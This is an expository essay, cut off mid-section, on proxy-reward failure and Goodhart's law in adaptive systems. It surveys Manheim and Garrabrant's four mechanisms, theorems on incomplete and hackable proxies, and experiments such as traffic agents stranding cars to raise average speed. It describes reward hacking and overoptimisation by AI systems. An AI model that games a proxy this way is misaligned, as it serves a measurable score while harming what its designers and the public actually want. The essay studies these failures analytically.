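# Proxy-Reward Failure and Constrained Objectives in Adaptive Optimisation Systems

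## Adaptive systems and the proxy rewards that steer them

An adaptive optimisation system changes its own behaviour to raise a score. Examples include a website that tests which headlines draw more clicks, a program that learns backgammon by playing, and a chatbot in training. A government office is also such a system if its managers keep moving staff to whatever work improves the quarterly figures. The owners of these systems seldom want the score for its own sake. The website's publisher wants readers who come back, but counts clicks because they are easy to count.

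The *true objective* is what the designers or the public want. It usually can't be fully measured, so the system gets a *proxy reward* instead, which is a score that somebody can compute. The system's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. A policy can be a fixed choice or a set of probabilities, such as choosing one kind of case six times in ten and another kind four times in ten. The *base policy* is the known behaviour from which optimisation starts and against which the owners can measure change.

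### One turn of the loop

In the *adaptive loop*, a system observes its situation, acts, records a score and changes its policy so that the next score is likely to be higher. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard the system searches for high scores, and it increases with more training steps, a larger model or a longer list of candidates.

The simplest kind of system is a bandit, named after the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to decide which lever to pull next. Similarly, the headline tester uses its record so far to choose a headline for each visitor, then notes whether the visitor clicked. After the *n*th trial of a headline, the program moves that headline's average score toward the new score by 1/*n* of the gap between them. Headlines with high averages then get more visitors, but the program still shows the others to a few visitors because it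 can't score a headline it never tries. Its current choice doesn't change the options it will have with the next visitor.

A reinforcement learner acts over many steps, and each action changes the situation it faces next. In backgammon, a move's benefit may appear only twenty moves later, so the program needs a way to assign credit for a win to the moves that led to it. It keeps an estimate of the reward still to come from each position. After each move, it shifts the previous position's estimate towards the sum of the reward just received and the new position's estimate. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the word "reward" to the study of animal behaviour and the mathematics to control engineering. They also describe the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With a factor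 of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

The policy describes what such a learner does in each situation, but not how often each situation arises. The *occupancy measure* describes how often the system visits each situation and takes each action there.

With a language model, the loop has an extra part called a *reward model*, a second model that can rate any text. In the method that Lambert and colleagues describe, crowdworkers compare pairs of texts, and their pooled choices train the reward model. The language model then receives a prompt (the observation), writes a response (the action) and gets a rating from the reward model (the score). A training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make highly rated responses more probable. The base policy is the language model before this stage. An *evaluator* is whatever produces the score.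 Instead of a reward model, it can be, for example, a suite of tests for computer code or another model acting as judge.

In 2023, Lambert and colleagues raised concerns about what this last step inherited from control engineering. Engineers had used these methods on problems with a clear definition of success, such as moving a machine with the least energy. There is no such definition for a model of human preferences, but the optimisation methods stayed much the same. The system treats the higher-rated answer as better because the loop contains no other measure of quality.

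### Why designers settle for a proxy

A benefits agency may want its decisions to leave people correctly paid and able to cope, but it will only find out years later whether they did. Finding out sooner would require experts to re-examine every file, which most agencies cannot afford. People also disagree about the goal, such as how much distress is justified to recover a given sum. Some of what matters is never recorded, such as a claim that someone was too frightened to make.

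John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that doing without a proxy in complex systems is very difficult or impossible, for three reasons. First, many goals cannot be observed without excessive expense or effort. Second, a perfect proxy would have to account for every future consequence of every action, which only an all-knowing predictor could do. Third, choosing consistently between any two options requires ranking them on a single scale, however many considerations are involved, although they concede that not all goals fit on one scale. Even a designer who measures a dozen things well must therefore combine them into one number, using weights that somebody could dispute.

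Exams are a common example. In an interview with the University of Bonn (2023), Oliver Braganza, who co-wrote the article, pointed out that test scores stand in for knowledge, and that students or teachers may find ways to raise the scores without anyone learning more.

### From a remark about money to a general account

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, began in monetary policy. His *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) looked back on a troublesome attempt to operate a new approach that Britain's monetary authorities had adopted in 1971. The law, as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), is that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". That paper sorts the ways this happens into four mechanisms. In *Goodhart's law* (2015), an entry in *The Encyclopedia of Central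 Banking*, Goodhart recalls that central banks had each targeted the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the chosen targets had the worst breakdowns. He adds that authorities who set a target like to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation that they notice. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes him calling the law a throwaway line in a speech.

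Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about the evaluation of social programmes in the same decade, argued that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt that number and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. One of his cases came from Texarkana, where outside contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school and were paid according to gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence. His law goes further than Goodhart's on a point that matters a good deal for public bodies, because it covers harm to the activity being measured, such as the teaching in Texarkana, as well as to the measure.

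From management research, John and colleagues cite Steven Kerr's 1975 article for cases in which employees pursue performance indicators or quarterly returns when the firm's goal is profit or lasting value. The sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's open scholarship glossary, traces it to her 1997 article on British universities. That article, *'Improving ratings'*, is about the spread of audit, as national bodies came to examine universities' teaching, research and administration. Her sentence is catchier than Goodhart's, but it also makes a stronger claim, which is harder to defend than the tendency he described.

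John and colleagues try to explain all of these cases together, and begin with a rat-control programme in Hanoi. In the spring of 1902, French officials there feared plague and paid rat catchers for every dead rat. Deliveries soared, but the rat population in the sewers seemed unaffected. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent for each tail instead and opened the scheme to all residents. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because catchers had released them to breed. Some residents farmed rats. When the programme ended, they released the animals, which were now worthless to them, and the number of rats surged.

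The general account has four parts: a *regulator* with a *goal*, the *agents* whose behaviour it influences, and a *proxy* on which it bases rewards or selection. In Hanoi these were the colonial government, fewer rats, the residents and the rat tails. Pressure towards what the authors call proxy failure arises under two conditions. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, and the system must be complex enough to contain several causes that affect the proxy and the goal differently. Some actions serve only the goal (keeping food waste out of the sewers, say), some serve both (killing wild rats), and some serve only the proxy. Rewarding the proxy draws effort towards actions that serve only the proxy, which are often easier, and possibly away from those that serve only the goal. Rat farming wasted effort and also harmed the goal directly.

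A proxy can fail without anyone cheating. A blind search through many options will eventually find those that raise the proxy most efficiently, whatever they do to the goal, and the paper takes machine-learning research as evidence that optimising a proxy causes the failure, rather than human cunning. But optimisation pressure does not guarantee failure. A proxy may inflate, as school grades have, and still carry information; it may have a causal tie to the goal that no one can fake; or the regulator may itself face competition that penalises a bad proxy. The paper also proposes that more complex systems are more prone to failure, but acknowledges that this has not been rigorously tested. The account is best read as a list of conditions to look for, which is more useful to a designer than a law without exceptions.

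In one of the twenty commentaries published with the article, *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, Pernu (2024) objected to the vocabulary. He argued that if proxy failure needs no intentions, talk of goals and agents is misleading, and the account should start from adaptive control, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a target under uncertain or changing conditions. He described two adaptive systems joined by feedback, where one sends a signal to control the other, which changes in response. Whether the result is a failure depends on the observer's perspective. For example, an addiction ruins a person's long-term plans even though the dopamine system is working as it should.

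John and colleagues readily accepted the last point, since on their view a proxy fails only relative to a stated regulator, goal and agent. They did not accept that control theory gets rid of goals, because a controller needs a target state, which is itself a goal. That reply seems right for any system that people build or run. Pernu concedes that adaptive control has no single agreed conceptual framework, so the promised gain in precision has not yet been achieved. His question about whose failure it is remains important, because an agency, its ministry and the people who claim from it can want different things, and somebody has to take responsibility for choosing which of these to call the true objective.

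### An agency that reviews benefit claims

The following example and its numbers are invented, though real agencies do use scores to pick claims for review. An agency checks three kinds of benefit claims for overpayment, and its software decides what share of reviews each kind gets. The proxy reward is money recovered per review. The true objective is public value per review, which the agency cannot observe.

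| Kind of claim | Share of reviews under the base policy | Money recovered per review (proxy reward) | Public value per review (true objective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60 | 20 |
| B | 38% | 100 | 60 |
| C | 2% | 140 | −60 |

C claimants are vulnerable people who repay without contesting errors, so reviews of their claims bring in the most money but also do harm. The proxy works very well for comparing A and B, because a review that recovers 40 more is also worth 40 more to the public.

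In symbols, π(*a*) is the share of reviews that the policy π gives to kind *a*, and π₀ is the base policy. Write *r*(*a*) for the proxy reward and *u*(*a*) for the true objective. The averages under a policy are then

R(π) = Σ π(*a*) · *r*(*a*)  and  U(π) = Σ π(*a*) · *u*(*a*),

with the sums running over the three kinds. For the base policy,

R(π₀) = 0.60 × 60 + 0.38 × 100 + 0.02 × 140 = 76.8

U(π₀) = 0.60 × 20 + 0.38 × 60 + 0.02 × (−60) = 33.6.

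Suppose that the agency has as many claims of each kind as it wants to review, and that the figures per review stay constant. The software is then a bandit with three levers. Its running averages for A, B and C settle near 60, 100 and 140, and the policy with the highest proxy reward gives every review to C. Under that policy, the proxy average rises from 76.8 to 140 and the true average falls from 33.6 to −60. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true objective, and here it involved no deceit. The best policy for the public would have given every review to B, for a true average of 60 and a proxy average of 100.

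A bandit has no changing situations to keep track of, so its occupancy measure is just the list of shares. If today's reviews changed tomorrow's claims, the agency would need the full version. With *s* for the situation, *t* for the time step and γ for a discount factor below 1, it is

μ(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · Pr(*s*ₜ = *s*, *a*ₜ = *a*),

where the sum runs over all steps from *t* = 0 and the factor (1 − γ) makes the entries add up to one. The average proxy reward becomes Σ μ(*s*, *a*) · *r*(*s*, *a*), and the same goes for *u*. It follows that two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same on both counts, provided that reward and value depend only on the situation and the action.

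Last comes a measure of how far a policy has moved. The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) compares two probability distributions:

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*a*) · ln(π(*a*) / π₀(*a*)).

The divergence is the average, over the new policy's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio between each action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the base policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed and infinite if the new policy does something the base policy never did. Giving every review to B produces a divergence of ln(1/0.38), or 0.97 nats, while giving every review to C produces ln(1/0.02), or 3.91 nats. The divergence is much larger for C because only about twenty in every thousand reviews went to C under the base policy. The agency therefore had the least experience with the claims it reviewed when following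 the proxy.

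## Why a proxy and its goal come apart

The agency's lack of experience with C claims is only one reason a proxy can fail. The reason matters because a remedy for one kind of failure may not help with another. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Later researchers address the harder question of when the gap between a proxy and its goal must cause harm.

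### Four mechanisms

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players tend to be better than average, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best, because height is only one part of ability. Suppose the proxy score is X + Z, where X is an option's true value and Z is an error unrelated to X. Picking options with high scores then selects partly for high value and partly for errors that happen to raise the score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the only mechanism that no choice of inexact measure can avoid.

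Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how much of the apparent gain is real. If X and Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected true value of an option with proxy score *p* is

E[X | X + Z = *p*] = E[X] + (*p* − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The bracket is the apparent gain, the amount by which the option's score exceeds the average score. The fraction after it is the share of that gain that is real. Suppose an agency estimates the public value of reviewing each claim, and its errors have the same variance as the values. The fraction is then one half, so a claim that scores 40 points above average has an expected value only 20 points above average. If the errors have three times the variance of the values, the fraction is one quarter and the claim's expected value is 10 points above average.

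As long as the true values vary, the fraction is positive, and the expected true value rises with the proxy score. Noise of this kind makes the expected gains from selection smaller than the gains in the proxy score, but it cannot turn them into losses. It therefore cannot explain why the agency's true average fell from 33.6 to −60. Gao and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their experiment, in which the true score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. They concluded that either the noise broke their assumptions or another mechanism was involved.

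The formula also holds approximately when X is normal and the errors are small and bounded, but it can fail when very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. An extremely high score is then more likely to come from a very large error than from an excellent option, so the expected true value falls back towards the average.

*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. Sometimes the designer's model was too simple. A curve fitted to ordinary cases can leave out terms that are tiny there, and selection then moves to cases where those terms dominate. In other cases the relationship itself changes. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so a given reading means more damage in a storm than on an ordinary day. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional failure to interpolation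 and extremal failure to extrapolation, and considers extremal failure harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. In the claims example, money recovered was a good guide for 98% of the reviews under the base policy, but the software then moved every review to the C claims, which made up the other 2%.

*Causal* failure happens when somebody acts on a correlation and the action changes it. In the crudest case, a teacher changes the grades. A planner may use a model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, then build so many there that they alter the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even if the model was accurate beforehand. They also describe a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests had been correlated partly because pupils differed in those skills, so the training weakens the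 correlation.

*Adversarial* failure requires another party with its own goals, such as Hanoi's rat farmers. It can also happen without a bounty. If a software firm knows that an agency will buy whichever tool recovers the most money in a trial, it can tune its tool to the trial, and the agency's selection process then serves the firm's interests.

The mechanisms often occur together. More careful measurement reduces noise, and a wider range of test cases may expose an extremal failure before the system reaches it, but neither does much to stop a firm that knows what the test contains from gaming it.

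### What the proxy leaves out

One common defect of a proxy is that it omits something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the world as L attributes, such as revenue or well-being, where people want more of each. The attributes compete for a shared resource, so they can't all be high at once, and each has a minimum value. The designer supplies a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. The system then changes the world in small steps, within the resource limit, to raise the proxy towards its highest attainable value.

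Their first theorem states that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Suppose that an omitted attribute were still above its floor at the end. The system could lower it slightly, spend the freed resource on an attribute that the proxy does count, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. The system lowers omitted attributes because this frees resources for the counted ones, which requires no hostility to anything.

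Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model expresses by requiring the squares of the four attributes to add up to no more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. With invented starting values and a floor of zero, the system might go through these stages:

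| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy reward | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first half of the process helps everyone. After that, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain in revenue, and the site ends up worse than it began.

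The floor might be tolerable, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, so their first theorem doesn't prove serious harm. Their second theorem does, under the condition that, for every level of true value *u*, the set of states that the resource allows and that are worth at least *u* is compact. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that the resource doesn't allow or that is worth less than *u*. The theorem states that this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, every *u* and every omitted attribute, optimising the proxy brings true value down to *u* or below, provided that the attribute's floor is low enough.

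Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. If each extra unit of revenue adds less value for the resources it uses, while losses of well-being continue to do harm, the trade must eventually do more harm than good. The theorem covers every path that pushes the proxy to its limit, so the search method makes no difference. The amount of harm depends on how low the floor is. Suppose reviewers at the benefits agency can spend time recovering money or explaining decisions, and the proxy counts only the money. Explanation will fall to whatever minimum the law or the managers enforce.

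One of the paper's two proposed remedies is to make the system leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in true value, because nothing else has changed. But this constraint is hard for designers to specify when they can't list everything that matters.

The other remedy is for people to keep revising the proxy. Without further assumptions this guarantees nothing, because a system could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacted. The only safe move would be to switch it off at once. Revision can work if the system is efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only when the proxy benefits from the resources. An attribute's *sensitivity* is the true value gained per unit of resource spent on it. If the proxy also contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, a small enough step that raises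 the proxy raises true value too.

For the recommendation site, an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). At the start this is 1/2 for revenue and engagement quality and 1/14 for the other two, so the designer's proxy is initially the right one. All four sensitivities reach 1/10 at the midpoint, where somebody should stop the system. Combining the two remedies provably leads to the best attainable state if the people in charge choose the most and least sensitive attributes as the proxy at each step while everything else stays fixed. Both methods of revision assume that people can see the current state and know what matters most in it, which is a large part of the original problem for a quantity such as community well-being.

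### Counting everything at the wrong rate

Adding the missing attributes to a proxy may not be enough to fix it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports a criticism by Neth that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered only proxies with missing attributes. The paper analyses proxies that respond to every attribute, but in a simpler way than people do, and finds that these can fail badly too.

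One example is a restaurant run by an AI agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on each. With a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. The best affordable combinations form a frontier, along which one quantity can rise only if the other falls. At one end, the restaurant serves many meals but no customers are satisfied. A proxy that increases with both quantities can still peak at that end if it gives enough weight to meals.

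The theorem generalises this. A proxy is η-catastrophic if strong enough optimisation is certain to bring expected human value down to η or below. When the set of feasible states is bounded, some proxy that increases with every attribute is η-catastrophic if and only if some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people. A complete list of attributes is therefore enough only when people could live with every point on the frontier. It does guarantee that the system ends up on the frontier and wastes nothing. The system can end up in the worst feasible state only if the feasible region has an unusual shape, which the paper calls "not terribly natural".

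In another result from the same paper, a designer samples possible states of the world and checks that the system's values very rarely differ from people's by more than a small tolerance. In a bounded, continuous world, some proxy will pass this test and still lead to the worst state, however strict the test is. One such proxy is a close copy of human values with a spike added at the worst state, so narrow that the sample will almost never hit it. The paper's simpler, finite example is a railway junction with four possible settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the crash a 1 is right about three of the four settings, and an optimiser that follows it will choose the crash.

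The claims example has the same structure. Under the base policy, money recovered exceeds public value by exactly 40 on 98% of reviews and by 200 on the other 2%, so an auditor who sampled past reviews would see a nearly perfect proxy.

These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they do not establish how often training produces one. The spiked proxy is artificial, and Cross and colleagues expect that the most natural proxies to pass a strict test would serve people well. Estimating the danger would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce, and there is no settled model of that. The results do show that agreement on sampled cases does not guarantee that a proxy is safe to optimise without limit.

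A proxy can also fail by rewarding something that the true objective does not. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example involving an instrumental goal, meaning a state that is useful only because it leads to the real goal. Reaching the real goal gives a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy matches the true reward except that it gives M/20 at the instrumental goal, the agent maximises the proxy by staying there. The error is only a twentieth of the main reward, but the agent can collect it at every step, so it never goes on to the real goal.

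### Why nearly every proxy permits a bad trade

If omissions, weights and additions can all cause trouble, a designer might look for a proxy that is imperfect but safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made that idea precise. In the notation of the claims example, where R is the average proxy reward and U the average true value, a proxy and a true objective are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

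R(π) < R(π′)  and  U(π) > U(π′).

A proxy and the true objective are an *unhackable* pair on a set of policies if moving from one policy π in the set to another, π′, never raises the proxy while lowering the true value.

One example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is imperfect but unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If it rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the reverse. Omitting part of the goal from a proxy is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell by inspection which omissions are.

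This robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The prospects are much worse for most learning systems, which can adjust probabilities, because expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure. It is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy earns it. If a policy shifts a little of its activity from one action to another, expected reward changes by the amount shifted times the difference between the two rewards, whatever the policy was doing before.

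In the claims example, moving one review from A to C raises the money recovered by 140 − 60 = 80. It changes public value by −60 − 20, a loss of 80. The same trade is open to every policy that still gives A some reviews. More generally, suppose that the agency moves *b* reviews from A to B and *c* reviews from A to C. The changes are

proxy reward: 40*b* + 80*c*

true value: 40*b* − 80*c*.

Because the agency can choose *b* and *c* separately, it can always find a mixture that raises one total and lowers the other, unless the two expressions are proportional with a positive factor. With A and B scored as they are, the only safe score for a C review is therefore −20, which would make the proxy equal to true value plus 40 for every review. Suppose the designers know C reviews do harm and cut the score from 140 to 0. Moving seven reviews from A to B and four from A to C still changes the proxy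 by 280 − 240 = 40 and true value by 280 − 320 = −40.

Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. If a set of policies contains an open set, meaning that there is room to adjust the probabilities slightly in every direction, then a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy in the set the same score, as a constant reward does, or both rank the policies alike. A constant reward gives a system nothing to learn from, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly is as good as the true objective. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant reward, which makes the theorem sound stronger than it is.

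A third option is to restrict the set of policies. On any finite set of policies that differ in their occupancy measures, there is always a proxy that is unhackable without being constant or ranking everything correctly. Suppose the agency must give all its reviews to one kind of claim, and the proxy scores A and B at 1 and C at 0. The proxy ties A with B, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. If the agency can divide its reviews among kinds of claim, the proxy becomes hackable. Giving 90% of reviews to B and 10% to C scores 0.9 and has a true average of 48, while giving them all to A scores 1 and has a true average of 20. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, since those sets also contain open sets.

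Some restrictions do work. If the agency fixes the share of C reviews at 2%, only trades between A and B remain, and money and public value agree exactly on those trades.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, even though an optimiser would hardly ever find them. It also ignores the size of the loss and the direction in which training moves. The repaired proxy with C at 0 is hackable, but a system that maximises it gives every review to B, which is the best policy for the public. Hackability means that a bad trade exists, not that a system will make it. A later definition, related to limits on how far a system may move, compares the system with its base policy instead. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and colleagues advised limiting the available policies or the optimisation, and using a learned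 reward to help train a policy that somebody then validates before use.

### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a very capable system would do far worse than make some bad trades. Its model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer's true reward assigns each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent gets a proxy reward that is fixed in advance and also depends only on outcomes, which makes it "consequentialist" in the paper's sense. The agent knows exactly how the environment responds to each policy and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

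They define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary target, so they expect this value to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value. They place a safety threshold between the two and call anything below it catastrophic. Since the threshold may be as high as the contemporary value, a result only slightly worse than the untrained robot's can count as catastrophic.

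The main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain. Write V† for the threshold, V₀ for the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and *p* for attainability, the chance that a capable agent aiming for a particular outcome could bring it about, taking the outcome for which this chance is highest. To keep expected performance at or above the threshold, the proxy needs at least

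(1/*p*) · D(V† ‖ V₀) bits,

where D is the KL divergence, in bits instead of nats, between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that does so with probability V₀.

The factor 1/*p* arises because describing a single safe outcome achieves little if the agent can't reach it. The proxy must in effect list enough safe outcomes for the agent to be able to reach at least one, and on average the agent would have to go through about 1/*p* of them to find one.

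The amount of information the designer must supply depends heavily on *p*. In an invented example with V† = 0.5 and V₀ = 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits. A person who says which of two responses is better supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million such comparisons. If *p* is one in a thousand, the minimum drops to about 2,300 bits, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues believe that realistic numbers are far worse than either. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is a whole future of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

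That estimate relies on the theorem's most doubtful assumption, that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, learning that one future is good gives no information about another that differs by a single log entry. To address this, the paper proves a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and all members of a group have the same reward. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the chance of reaching a group. The paper argues that *p* would remain tiny because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

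This is the weakest step. A huge number of futures fit the description "The power stayed on and nobody tampered with the safety limits", and a capable agent could reach one of them in almost any environment. If human preferences follow broad descriptions like that one, *p* is close to 1 and the minimum is small. The paper's estimate is closer to the truth if good and bad futures are mixed together in fine detail, and the theorem doesn't establish which case holds.

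The paper's other main result is more hopeful. It concerns an agent that trades expected proxy reward against the KL divergence from a starting distribution, here a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies, rather than a perfect maximiser. A number λ sets the optimisation pressure. If some of those starting policies are sometimes better than others, then however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ let the agent do better than the contemporary value. This is called Goldilocks' Law: the right amount of capability produces something valuable, but too much leads to catastrophe under the conditions of the main theorem.

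Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". That may hold for the objectives, but the results may not apply to the systems those pipelines produce, which differ from the model's agent in several ways. Developers often keep a language model close to its pretrained version or stop training early, and Marklund and colleagues interpret both practices as limits on capability. These systems are therefore closer to the agent in Goldilocks' Law than to the perfect maximiser. Developers can also revise a reward after seeing what a system does, whereas the theorem assumes the designer specifies it only once, at the beginning. After training, developers often freeze the model's parameters, so it no longer explicitly maximises any reward. The paper leaves open whether a frozen model might still behave as if it did.

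The starting point also differs. The paper's baseline policy is safe because it knows nothing and is therefore incompetent. A pretrained language model has learned a great deal about the world before anyone gives it a reward, and a benefits agency's existing routine already affects people's lives. Staying close to either is only as safe as the model or routine already was. Goldilocks' Law also guarantees that a suitable λ exists but provides no method for finding it, so in practice developers have to measure how true performance changes as optimisation pressure increases. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), one recent attempt to do this, defines overoptimisation as the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true one.

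## What happens to the true objective as optimisation grows stronger

Measuring overoptimisation requires both a proxy score and a true score for the same behaviour, but the true score is usually unavailable outside the laboratory. Researchers have therefore used simulations in which they define both rewards, or have treated one large model's ratings as the true score. They then keep the proxy fixed, increase the optimisation pressure and record both scores.

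### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic attempt to study this question. It used nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. The proxies had three kinds of flaw. A *misweighting* proxy gives the right quantities the wrong weights. An *ontological* proxy replaces one quantity with another meant to express the same idea, such as commuting time with average speed. A *scope* proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area.

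The experiments trained agents on each of nine proxies and mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 in parameters. Five of the proxies led to a fall in true reward. In four of those cases, the fall was sudden because the agent's behaviour became qualitatively different once the network passed a certain size.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True reward as the network grew |
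|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No fall |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Speed recorded only near the junction | Scope | Sudden fall |
| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Misweighting | No fall |
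| Epidemic | No political cost | Ontological | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No fall |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost to the patient | Ontological | Gradual fall |

In the traffic case with average speed as the proxy, cars join a highway from a slip road. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars. The agent sets the acceleration of the rest, using their positions and speeds and those of the cars just ahead and behind. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the slip road. The far more numerous cars on the main road no longer had to brake, so average speed rose even though the passengers in the stopped cars made no progress. With invented numbers, if 21 cars average 22 metres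 per second when they merge, and stopping one lets the other 20 travel at 25, the average rises to 23.8.

The epidemic simulation used data from Austin, Texas. Each day the agent saw test results, but not the true number of infections, and could raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions on a five-stage scale. The true reward combined health, economic and political costs, and the proxy left out the political cost. Larger networks tightened restrictions much earlier than smaller ones. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which the proxy rewarded, but it meant strict rules while hospitals still looked quiet. Pan and colleagues counted that as a failure because people may resist restrictions they see no reason for.

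Not everyone would agree, since a health minister might well prefer the larger network's policy. The insulin result is similarly debatable. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the patient's expected cost, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. A patient with good insurance would call the same change an improvement. Two of the five failures therefore count as failures only under a debatable choice of true objective, whereas hardly anyone would defend leaving cars stranded on the slip road.

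A proxy that does no harm under one kind of optimisation pressure may fail under another. Pan and colleagues found that a Riverraid proxy with too little weight on smooth movement did no harm as the network grew, but when they trained the agent on it for longer, true reward rose with the proxy and then fell. They also increased the pressure in two other ways. Letting the traffic agent choose its acceleration more finely lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. More random testing in the epidemic simulation, which gave the agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect.

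The correlation between proxy and true reward would have given little warning. Over 30 runs of each policy, it was usually strong and positive, even for agents that were already sacrificing true reward. Only the proxy that replaced commuting time with average speed had a negative correlation. Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller network that people had checked. On at least one task, each detector told acceptable policies from problematic ones less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

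### Why the true score turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the downturn geometrically. It uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement learner, in which the next situation depends only on the current situation and action. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the entries of its occupancy measure, and together these points form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in this shape, and moving in that direction raises the reward fastest.

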